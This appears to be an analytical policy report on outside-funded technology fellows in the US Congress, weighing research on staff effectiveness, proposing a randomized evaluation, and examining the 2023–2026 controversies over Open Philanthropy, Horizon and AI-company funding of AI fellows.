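Having more legislative staff, or spending more on them, made no detectable difference. Crosson and colleagues conclude that Congress would gain more from keeping its most experienced aides than from hiring more aides or raising pay for all staff. Two of them, Volden and Wiseman, have since argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, for investing in experienced staff.

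Comparing members with themselves over time does not fully answer the objection that keen lawmakers keep their staff longer, although the researchers say it does. A member's ambitions can change, and one who decides to push a major bill may keep a veteran aide for that reason. The result for first-term members is weaker still, because it compares different newcomers with each other, and those who hire experienced staff may already be more serious about legislating.

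Taken literally, these results offer little support for one-year fellows. A fellow starts with no experience in Congress and leaves with one year of it. For the average member, another year of combined staff experience is associated with a rise of about half a percent in the score. But the study measured years served in Congress, while fellows are supposed to be valuable for their experience elsewhere. The score also excludes letters, hearings and amendments, which account for much of fellows' work. The study therefore cannot show that fellows are useless, but it does undermine any claim that a year in Congress makes a technologist as good at getting bills passed as a veteran staffer.

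*Puppetmasters or Pawns* (Kao and Ji, 2025) gives more encouraging evidence of what one person can do. It uses House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 personal-office aides who changed offices. If office B starts producing more bills when an aide arrives from office A, and office A produces fewer, the aide probably made a difference. On this basis, staff account for around 40 percent of the gap in bills between high-output and low-output offices. Most aides had almost no effect on the number of bills, in many cases because their jobs didn't involve legislation, but a few were about as productive as the members themselves.

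Kao and Ji found that aides affected their new office in the quarter they arrived, but could no longer distinguish any effect on the old office in the quarter the aides left. This suggests that a fellow can be useful during a short stay, but that the benefits may end when the fellow leaves. The finding about arrivals applies less well to fellows than the finding about departures, because the aides who moved had spent nearly four years in Congress on average and already knew how an office works, while a new fellow has to learn. House payroll records also would not show fellows, because the House does not pay them.

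The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Some aides matter a great deal, but total years of service across a staff is a poor way to identify them. A gifted newcomer could be worth more to an office than a mediocre veteran, so it matters more that a sponsor chooses its fellows well than that it chooses many.

The evidence on committees is thinner. Ommundsen (2023) found in *The Institution's Knowledge* that Senate committees whose staff had more years of experience were more productive. But productive committees may also keep good staff more easily, so the experience could partly result from the productivity.

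The closest thing to a natural experiment came in 1995, when the House abolished a group of officially supported caucuses that had their own staff. According to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, the members who led these caucuses became less effective than similar colleagues in the same party. The staff they lost had given legislators tailored information, much as a technical fellow does. But those staff worked in established teams, and the House was changing in many other ways that year.

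### Kosar's objection that fellows rotate out

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, before Congress can build lasting expertise. "You're just bringing people in for a short term, and then they're rotating off," he said. On this view, a sponsor could place fellows for twenty years without leaving Congress more knowledgeable about technology.

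Kao and Ji's finding that an aide's effect ends when the aide leaves supports him, as does experience in Britain, where the research funder UKRI pays for academics to spend a year in government departments and similar bodies. *Stepping Up* (Morris and Tofts, 2025) evaluated the 2023 round of 47 fellows through focus groups and interviews. Hosts said they had gained analytical skill, new methods and contacts in universities. But fellows and hosts consistently said the twelve-month placement was too short to finish projects or embed what people had learned, and Morris and Tofts recommend extending the whole fellowship from eighteen months to two years. Civil servants also changed jobs so often that fellows struggled to maintain relationships with them.

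That last point weakens Kosar's comparison, because permanent staff rotate too. The average House aide in Kao and Ji's data stays in Congress for just over two years and holds a given job title for 1.3 years. Their records probably omit part of some careers, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, also found very high turnover and little policy experience. According to a staff survey summary hosted by Claremont McKenna College, even among staff who want to stay in the public sector, 55 percent plan to leave Congress. A one-year fellow therefore replaces someone who might have stayed for two or three years.

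The conversion figures also suggest that some expertise stays. If 27 percent of fellows become congressional staff, some may remain long enough to become the experienced aides whom Crosson and colleagues found so valuable. How much this adds depends on the job. Ilona Bodnar, from the class of 2025, became a technical policy advisor to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, covering emerging technology, procurement and cybersecurity, which looks like a post for a technologist. Dhruv Kathuria took an ordinary legislative assistant's job with a broad portfolio. If he filled a vacancy, his office gained an engineer but no extra person, and his successor may not have technical training.

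Kosar is right about most individual placements, but he would be wrong about the programmes as a whole if the fellows who moved into permanent government jobs stayed. Nobody has published how long they stay.

### Whether free staff let Congress avoid paying

Kosar also complains that Congress gets what it pays for, and that an office unwilling to pay is "left taking what people are willing to give you". A member who can get an engineer for free has less reason to hire one or to vote for a bigger staff budget.

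Outside-funded fellows are unlikely to explain the shortage across Congress, because there are too few of them. Ten TechCongress fellows a year save little money for a House with more than 9,000 staff. Congress also raised members' office allowances sharply in 2022, when outside-funded fellows were already common. A simpler explanation for its reluctance to spend more, which LegBranch mentions, is that voters dislike Congress and an opponent can easily turn a vote for its budget into an attack ad.

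Substitution is more plausible within a single office. By late 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy when AAAS sent them another to work on AI. Both were leading Senate negotiations on AI legislation, so they may have had enough work for two fellows. But an office that takes free technologists year after year without creating a post for one is doing what Kosar describes, and sponsors know which offices do this.

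Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation was more forgiving, telling Bordelon that relying on fellows was "suboptimal" but that programmes such as TechCongress and AAAS were a valuable stopgap while committees rebuild their expertise. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, giving a host office's view, similarly said that fellowships are an essential way for understaffed offices to recruit and train experts, and that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for them.

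Fellowships used as a stopgap should come with a plan for ending them. Morris and Tofts recommend that a British host that wants to keep a fellow beyond the normal term pay for the extra time itself. A Washington sponsor could similarly ask an office that has had two free fellows to create a paid technical post before it gets a third. A few offices would drop out, but the sponsor would learn more about how much offices valued the help from their responses than from any satisfaction survey.

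By Moore's figures, twice as many fellows want to stay as manage to, which he blames on tight budgets. Budgets are probably part of the reason, but some offices may also have decided, after a fellow's year there, that they would rather spend the salary on someone else.

### Permanent posts and technical units

Congress could hire the same people directly at little cost. Fifteen technologists at $130,000 each would cost just under $2 million a year in salaries, about 0.3 percent of what the House provided for members' offices in 2010. The first few salaries would probably be best spent on permanent committee posts, because chairs benefit more from experienced staff than other members do, though a specialist could still lose the job if the majority changed.

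A private funder cannot pay for permanent House staff, because the House's exception for educational fellowships does not cover them. A foundation that prefers permanent posts can only argue for them, and may wait years. This is the strongest practical argument for fellowships, at least until Congress acts.

Technical units in the congressional support agencies address the separate problem of retaining knowledge when people leave. The science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for both parties and stays in place after elections, and its reports remain available after the staff who wrote them leave. If an aide's contribution to a member's personal office ends when the aide leaves, a support agency is a better place to store knowledge than any member's office, regardless of who pays the aide.

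GAO's analysts cannot tell a senator which amendment to trade away, or join a meeting with a lobbyist at an hour's notice. They also need someone in the senator's office who can frame a useful request and understand the answer, or the office may never read their report. But an office that has a good fellow and no support agency has to rely on one person's knowledge. If Congress could expand only one with its own money, the added expertise would last longer at the agency.

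The growth of GAO's team, like a sponsor's total of fellows placed, only measures headcount. It does not show that Congress makes better decisions.

### A study that could settle the counterfactual effect

Comparing offices that had a fellow with offices that did not would be misleading, because the offices with fellows had asked for them and probably already cared more about technology. A fair comparison needs offices that wanted a fellow just as much but did not get one by chance.

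The matching process could produce comparable groups of offices with and without fellows. Horizon says most of its fellows receive several offers, so some offices that make an offer do not get a fellow. Before accepting, each fellow could tell an independent researcher which offers they consider equally good, and the researcher would choose one of those offices at random. Offices would still choose whom to interview, and no fellow would have to join an office they did not want. Fellows with a clear favourite would go there, and the researcher would leave them out of the main comparison.

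Congressional offices have accepted random assignment before. In a trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that connects congressional staff with academics who study the problems the staff are working on, researchers randomly chose which offices received this help. *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (Social Science Space, 2024), written by one of the trial's organisers, reports that those offices introduced 23 percent more bills that referred to research evidence. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that they also placed 7 percent more value on using evidence to understand problems. A bill that mentions research is not necessarily better, so a trial of fellowships would need a more demanding outcome measure.

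The number of bills passed would be a poor measure of fellows' effect because members' legislative scores vary so widely. Even if a fellow raised a member's score as much as five more years of experience in the senior aide would, which would be remarkable, a simple comparison would need about 1,300 offices with fellows and 1,300 without to detect the effect. The House has 435 members. Adjusting for each member's past record would reduce the number of offices needed, but not nearly enough.

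Testing technical capacity directly would be better. Each office could receive a short briefing of the kind a company might send, containing a technical claim with a known flaw, such as an accuracy figure for an age filter that doesn't show how many children the filter misses. Staff would have a day to write questions for the company. Experts who did not know which offices had fellows would mark these questions, and could also mark the questions that members asked at real hearings.

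Offices would take the test before the fellow arrived, near the end of the fellowship, and again a year after the fellow left. Only the remaining staff would take the third test. A gain at the second test would show that the fellow helped. A gain at the third would show that the office had learned something, and would be the first good evidence against Kosar's objection. To keep the comparison fair, the offices that lost the draw could not have a fellow from the same sponsor until after the third test. They would have to wait about two years, and some would refuse.

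Sample size is the main obstacle. The table shows how many offices a trial would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It gives the difference in standard deviations, a common measure of how much offices vary. A gain of half a standard deviation would lift an average office above about 69 percent of its peers.

| True difference | Offices needed in each group | Years with 15 fellows a year | Years with 40 fellows a year |
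|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 27 | 10 |

TechCongress places about 15 fellows a year. A study of its fellows alone could detect a very large effect in two years but would need more than a decade to detect a modest one. If only half the fellows agreed to a lottery, the study would take twice as long. Using each office's first test as a baseline would shorten it somewhat.

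Sponsors would therefore have to pool their fellows. AAAS had 26 in the Senate alone in 2017–2018, so a joint trial with TechCongress and Horizon could plausibly reach 40 fellows a year. But the result would be an average across quite different programmes, and a geneticist advising on health might have a very different effect from an AI engineer advising on chip exports.

The researchers should also record whether each office that loses the draw takes a fellow from another sponsor, hires a technologist with its own money, or goes without. This would test the worry that free fellows displace permanent staff. They do if losing offices create paid technical posts more often than winning offices. If winning offices create more, the fellows are persuading their hosts to pay for technical staff.

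While a trial ran, sponsors could commission a cheaper study using existing records. TechCongress has published its fellows' names and offices, which a researcher could add to the House payroll data that Kao and Ji used. The combined data would show whether an office's output changed when a fellow arrived and whether the change lasted after the fellow left. The study would still measure output by counting bills, and with roughly a hundred fellows it could detect only large effects.

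A funder also needs to know whether the same money would have done more elsewhere. Morris and Tofts recommend that the next British evaluation compare fellowships with alternatives a host might prefer, including consultants, an additional analyst or a part-time course for an existing staff member. The course may be the most interesting comparison in Washington, because it would cost far less than a fellow and the person who took it would already know how the office works.

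## The 2023 dispute over who pays for AI fellows

In late 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published two reports about who was paying for the AI fellows in Congress. The first, *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (October 13), covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service and its first funder, Open Philanthropy. The second (December 3) covered a new group of AAAS fellows funded partly by five technology companies. A fellow can be very useful to an office and still nudge it towards rules that a funder wants. The critics in Bordelon's reports thought this was happening, while the sponsors, funders and senators denied it.

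### Horizon's fellows and Open Philanthropy's money

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him prepare AI legislation. Politico found that each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Other current and former Horizon fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

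The only funding figure Politico could give for the fellowship was the nearly $3 million that Open Philanthropy set aside for the first class in 2022. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since then, because the number depended on how many extended for a second year. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon now operated independently but did not answer when asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

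The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times Open Philanthropy's grant for the first class. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the two should not count as separate donors. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy individuals. Horizon was a separate organisation by then, but it evidently still depended heavily on the couple who had paid for its launch.

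Politico also described the foundation's ties to two AI companies. With OpenAI, they were:

- a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017
- a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, that OpenAI's Sam Altman led in 2016
- a director, Adam D'Angelo, who sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had also once shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

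### The AAAS fellows and the five companies

The December report was about six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate that October. Five had doctorates and two had worked for large technology companies. According to AAAS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the programme's money, roughly the cost of two fellows. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Bordelon found that one of those nonprofits was Horizon, which gave $150,000 in what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds".

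The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, that the next regular class would not arrive until September 2024, too late for the AI bills then under discussion. Parikh agreed to add a special group. Mundie then wrote to friends who ran technology companies and put in a small amount of his own money. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before.

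AAAS placed more than 270 other fellows that year, and a spokesperson told Bordelon that none of the five companies had paid for them. Its ordinary fellowships get most of their money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. The criticism therefore applies to only six of AAAS's fellows.

The two reports together put fellows in these offices:

| Office | Horizon fellow, October 2023 | AAAS AI fellow, December 2023 |
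|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich | Yes, on AI | Yes |
| Senator Rounds | Yes, on AI | Yes |
| Senator Young | Yes, on biosecurity | None reported |
| Senator Blumenthal | Yes, on AI | None reported |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Yes, later hired permanently | None reported |
| House Science Committee | Yes, on AI | None reported |
| Senate Banking Committee | None reported | Yes |
| Senators Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly | None reported | One each |

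The critics in Bordelon's reporting made three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the funders had a stake in the rules, that fellows drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that the resulting rules would protect the leading companies.

### Whether the funders had a stake

The five companies that gave to AAAS had a stake in AI policy, since Congress was deciding how to regulate them. They didn't deny this, but said they had no control over the fellows. Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, also said that no company could influence who was selected or where they worked.

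That is a good answer to anyone who suspects the companies of choosing friendly fellows, but not to Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO, who objects to the arrangement itself. He asked Bordelon to imagine Bank of America or Chase paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Without Mundie, there would probably have been no AI fellows from AAAS at all that autumn. He said he acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf. His defence was that good policy requires talking to the people building the technology, but Congress can hear from them at a hearing without their employers paying its staff.

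Open Philanthropy's stake is harder to assess because its ties to the two companies differ so much. The 2017 grant to OpenAI paid for safety work and, as Levine pointed out, bought no shares. Altman's investment in Asana gave him an interest in Moskovitz's company but gave Moskovitz none in OpenAI. These ties show that the people knew and helped each other, but gave Open Philanthropy no obvious way to profit from OpenAI's success.

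Anthropic is different because Moskovitz owned part of it. He told Politico that he would put any returns into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's 2026 article on Biden-era AI policy reports that in 2025 he moved the stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. These steps address the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but some financial interest remains because the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

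Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. Politico reported no specific reply about Karnofsky, whose marriage to Anthropic's president is the most awkward of the personal ties. Federal officials must stay out of matters in which their spouses have a financial interest. That rule does not apply to foundations, but if it did, it would presumably keep Karnofsky out of matters affecting Anthropic. Politico had no evidence that he dealt with fellows.

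A funder can also have a stake without a prospect of profit. Open Philanthropy filed its 2022 grant for the fellowship under biosecurity and the potential risks of advanced AI, two problems it wants governments to address. Moskovitz said his investment in Anthropic had the same goal as his philanthropy. Zwetsloot, however, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Both statements can be true, because a funder may expect well-informed staff to reach conclusions it likes even if the sponsor never asks for them.

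Stretton would not let fellows work on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest. Applied strictly, his rule would end most fellowships, and would even stop a health foundation from paying for a doctor who works on health bills. It makes more sense to treat companies and foundations differently. A company should not pay for a fellow who works on regulating that company, while a foundation with a cause should disclose the cause and the money.

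David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, argued for disclosure by asking how people would react if the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had a supposedly independent foundation pay for foreign policy experts in Congress. Fortune (2023) went too far when it described the network as "covertly wielding influence" four days after the October report. Horizon named its fellows and their previous employers on its website, which is how Politico learned that Blumenthal's fellow came from OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had published the first class's names and host offices. But neither organisation disclosed, when asked, how much of Horizon's current budget came from Moskovitz.

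### Whether fellows drew attention away from present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that in his experience Congress gives a technology issue one burst of attention and then moves on, which suggests it would have to choose between these concerns. RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds, replied that experts can study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. That is true, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress's limited attention.

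Open Philanthropy was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its followers consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for this belief. But Politico found that Open Philanthropy had written, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term effects. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page about the fellowship did not include the language about shared interests.

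The document does not prove that anyone screened applicants. It doesn't say that people without these interests would be turned away, and Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was paying for the programme directly. But an applicant who read it would reasonably conclude that caring about catastrophic risk could only help. People who shared the foundation's concerns were also more likely to hear about the fellowship and apply, so a class could lean strongly towards those concerns even if every interviewer was neutral.

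Nobody has published a survey of what Horizon fellows believed when they applied. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views. That impression came from socialising with them and is weak evidence, but the Examiner also reports that some fellows have published essays criticising predictions of an AI apocalypse and arguing against heavy regulation. Horizon would have had trouble recruiting these fellows if it had required a belief in catastrophe.

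The offices' descriptions of the fellows' work also give the critics only limited support. Young's spokesperson said his biosecurity fellow had little involvement in AI and was mainly helping with the senator's role on a biotechnology commission. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on chip manufacturing and research. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked on the committee's own priorities, including American competitiveness and trustworthy AI. The offices had reason to play down the fellows' influence, but the answers about Young's and Commerce's fellows are specific enough for colleagues to contradict if they were false.

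Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at a private Senate AI forum in September 2023, alongside chief executives and researchers. They had access to an important meeting, but this is less remarkable than it sounds. The two worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who were helping Schumer with the legislation. According to Fortune (2023), the Senate held nine such sessions that autumn, with 165 guests. Raji herself attended the September session. The photographs also cannot show whether the fellows suggested questions, took notes or just listened.

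The clearest example of a senator becoming more worried did not involve a placed fellow. Mitt Romney said that testimony from several experts, including the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott, had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that April to study the risks of advanced AI. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published in the same month as the October report, described several other new groups with links to effective altruism, some of which wanted limits on the development of advanced models. Another Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reports that more than half a dozen sceptical researchers thought funded staff were skewing the discussion of AI safety. They may have been right, but so many witnesses, think tanks and company executives were saying similar things that it is impossible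 to tell from this reporting how much the fellows added.

Raji's complaint about resources is easier to defend. Civil rights and consumer groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in late September 2023, which Senator Cory Booker attended, but they had no network of paid staff comparable to Open Philanthropy's. A funder who believed that Congress was neglecting AI bias could pay for fellows who specialise in it, which would answer the charge of imbalance better than asking Horizon's fellows to care less about catastrophe.

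### Whether licensing favours the leading companies

Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission before building or releasing certain AI models. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with one, so it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and other leaders. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would instead give smaller companies an advantage. The rules would impose costs on companies "that already have vast resources", he said, while smaller ones would not need a licence because they build less dangerous systems.

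Suppose that testing, lawyers and paperwork for a licence cost $5 million. OpenAI, which had a $13 billion partnership with Microsoft, could easily afford this, but a start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter of its money. If the law exempts smaller models, as Levine assumed, the start-up pays nothing and has a slight advantage until it tries to build a model good enough to challenge OpenAI and loses the exemption. Levine is therefore right about companies that stay small, but Raji's objection holds for those that want to catch up. A licensing law could reduce the burden on these companies with lower fees or free government testing for new entrants, but it could not remove it without letting dangerous models through.

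So licensing can help established companies, and they may also support it for honest reasons. OpenAI told Congress that safety requirements could involve a government-run licensing or registration system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023). In the same article, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised lawmakers to ask how any company's proposal would affect its profits. That is sensible advice, but higher profits would not prove that a proposal was bad, since a justified safety rule can also suit the companies best able to comply with it.

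Anthropic, the company Moskovitz had invested in, fits the critics' theory less well. In June 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". If Open Philanthropy was using fellows to win a licensing law for Anthropic's benefit, it was doing so against Clark's stated view. Clark might have been posturing, but the critics gave no evidence of it.

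Blumenthal's office is the most suspicious case Politico found. A fellow arrived directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured licensing, and the senator then proposed it. Blumenthal's spokesperson said that the senator makes his own decisions and puts consumers before industry, but would not say whether the fellow was working on the plan. The office could easily have answered that question. However, Altman had publicly recommended licensing that May at a hearing Blumenthal chaired, so the senator did not need a fellow to give him the idea.

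Politico had much better evidence about RAND. On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was unfinished and not a RAND report, and that funders did not influence its recommendations. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and in September he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

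In this case Politico named a proposal, its author and the number of staff who received it, but it had nothing comparable for any Horizon fellow. Neither of the 2023 reports shows a funder telling a fellow what to do, or traces a provision of a bill to a fellow. A Heinrich spokesperson said that his Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides, and an aide to Ron Wyden said the senator set the direction of his office's technology work. Fellows could still have influenced policy, because a fellow who writes the first draft of a memo can shape a decision without instructions from anyone, and the supervisor may never notice. The reports establish that the fellows had an opportunity to influence AI policy, but not that they used it for their funders. Congress never passed the Blumenthal and Hawley plan.

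### Senator Cruz's investigation

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation about staff paid by outsiders. The agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under President Biden's executive order on AI but reported hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz wondered who had done the work. In his letter to the science foundation, he cited Bordelon's October report as evidence that fellows might be serving their funders (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

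Cruz asked for each borrowed person's title, office and duties, along with the written agreement that the law requires. These were good questions because agencies did not have to report such assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, so outsiders could not easily count an agency's fellows.

Cruz's conclusions went well beyond his evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, quoted him as saying that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". His examples were the philanthropies of two billionaires, Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Neither man was then an executive of a leading AI company, and Cruz cited no case of a fellow changing a rule to benefit one. The same letter shows that borrowed staff are common in some agencies.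 The science foundation had requested money to help support 1,630 of them, most of whom would have had nothing to do with Moskovitz or AI.

Cruz's side of the Commerce Committee also had outside-funded help, from a TechCongress fellow who covered AI for the Republican staff in 2023. TechCongress had stopped taking company money by then, so Cruz was not attacking this arrangement. This suggests that he objected to particular funders rather than to placed fellows in general. In September 2024, he also asked RAND to identify every employee and fellow who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). He does not appear to have published any findings.

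### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

By autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner was making a different argument about Horizon, focused mainly on export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists support these controls because they worry about what China might do with powerful AI. The Examiner cited two Horizon fellows whose profiles mentioned the subject. One had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government.

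The Examiner's most important example was the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. The bill would have made chipmakers give American customers priority over foreign ones for their best chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

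The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped with the bill and got no answer, so its evidence is that the bill came from the office where the fellow worked. Many Republicans wanted to be tough on China, and Banks hardly needed a fellow to persuade him. But writing the details of a chip bill is the kind of work an office would give a technical fellow, so it isn't safe to assume that the fellow had no part in it either. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows "span the ideological spectrum", and that host offices decide what fellows work on.

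Critics' view of whose interests the fellows served had changed since 2023. Critics quoted in Politico feared that Horizon would help OpenAI and Anthropic keep out competitors. The Examiner was more concerned that fellows were promoting the goals of effective altruism. Export controls do not benefit the whole technology industry. They reduce sales for Nvidia, one of the five companies that paid for AAAS fellows in 2023. The GAIN AI Act might make it easier for American AI companies to get chips, but the Examiner noted that Altman had said a lack of high-end chips was not holding American companies back.

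The Examiner nevertheless repeated Stretton's 2023 remark that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". He had been talking about licensing and Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies, and the remark applies much less well to a bill that would restrict America's biggest chipmaker. Horizon's funders could have had both motives at different times. But matching a bill to a funder's interest proves very little if critics can do the same for every bill a fellow works on.

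The article also gives the best available count of Horizon's congressional placements by party, with nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. If the count is complete, fewer than a fifth of the 80 or so people Horizon had placed by January 2026 went to Congress. The difference between the parties could easily be due to chance, and the near-even split makes it hard to argue that Horizon serves one party. It does not address the Examiner's concern about export controls, which have supporters in both parties.

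### The attacks of 2026

Anthropic came up again in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, based on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents showed that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan helped restrict chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

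The government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so he was not a placed fellow. His possible conflict of interest came from his previous job, much as it would for an official hired from a company. He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner conceded that his ties to the think tank did not mean its donors had dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The same reasoning makes secret instructions a less likely explanation in Horizon's case, but it also means that a wealthy donor can affect policy just by helping like-minded people get into government.

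By September, senior officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, who runs its research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they led to regulation. A 2024 survey found that about 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left, which made the movement easy for Republicans to attack. Also in September, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies.

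The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, went furthest. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti claimed that effective altruist groups backed by Anthropic had already spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes. The release gives no source for that figure and does not mention fellows. Few of the 2026 attacks depend on anything a fellow did. They mostly treat a connection to effective altruism as damaging in itself, whereas the 2023 critics at least named offices and a policy.

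It has also become harder to treat "leading AI companies" as wanting the same rules. By June 2026, two networks of super PACs, one linked to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic, had spent more than $37 million on congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI wanted only federal regulation, while Anthropic wanted stricter rules and supported state laws as well. A fellow who helped write a bill that overrode state laws would please OpenAI and annoy Anthropic. Critics who suspect a fellow of working for the industry now need to say which part of it, and a sponsor with ties to only one company can be accused of taking sides.

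Horizon could lose placements because of the attacks even if none of the allegations about its fellows is true. It has placed people in the Defense Department, whose leaders now treat effective altruism as an opponent. A manager there who wants a Horizon fellow may have to defend the source of the fellow's salary to those leaders, and it would be easier to choose someone else. Republican members of Congress face less direct pressure, but an office that would not answer questions about its fellow in 2025 has even less reason to volunteer the information now. Continued silence would be unfortunate, because since 2023 both sides of this dispute have lacked the evidence that hosts could provide by describing plainly what their fellows worked on.

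## Rules that limit a funder's influence

A funder can affect policy through the choice of fellows, their training, the offices they join, the people they ask for advice and the jobs they want next. Neither of Politico's 2023 reports showed a funder giving a fellow instructions, so a rule against instructions would not address most of what critics feared.

### How money can work without instructions

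If 30 percent of a sponsor's applicants share its main funder's views, and interviewers are twice as likely to accept them as other applicants, about 46 percent of the class will share those views, even if no single rejection looks unfair. A funder could also shape a class by choosing its subjects, without knowing any applicant's name. Khan writes that TechCongress opened its 2026 class to specialists in climate, digital services, space and criminal justice, and found congressional offices eager to have them. There is no sign that a funder chose these subjects.

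Fellows learn from their training whom to take seriously. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows learn who the different players in policy are and hear from experienced guest speakers. He also said that Horizon does not impart policy positions. A sponsor could make such a claim easier to check by publishing its list of speakers.

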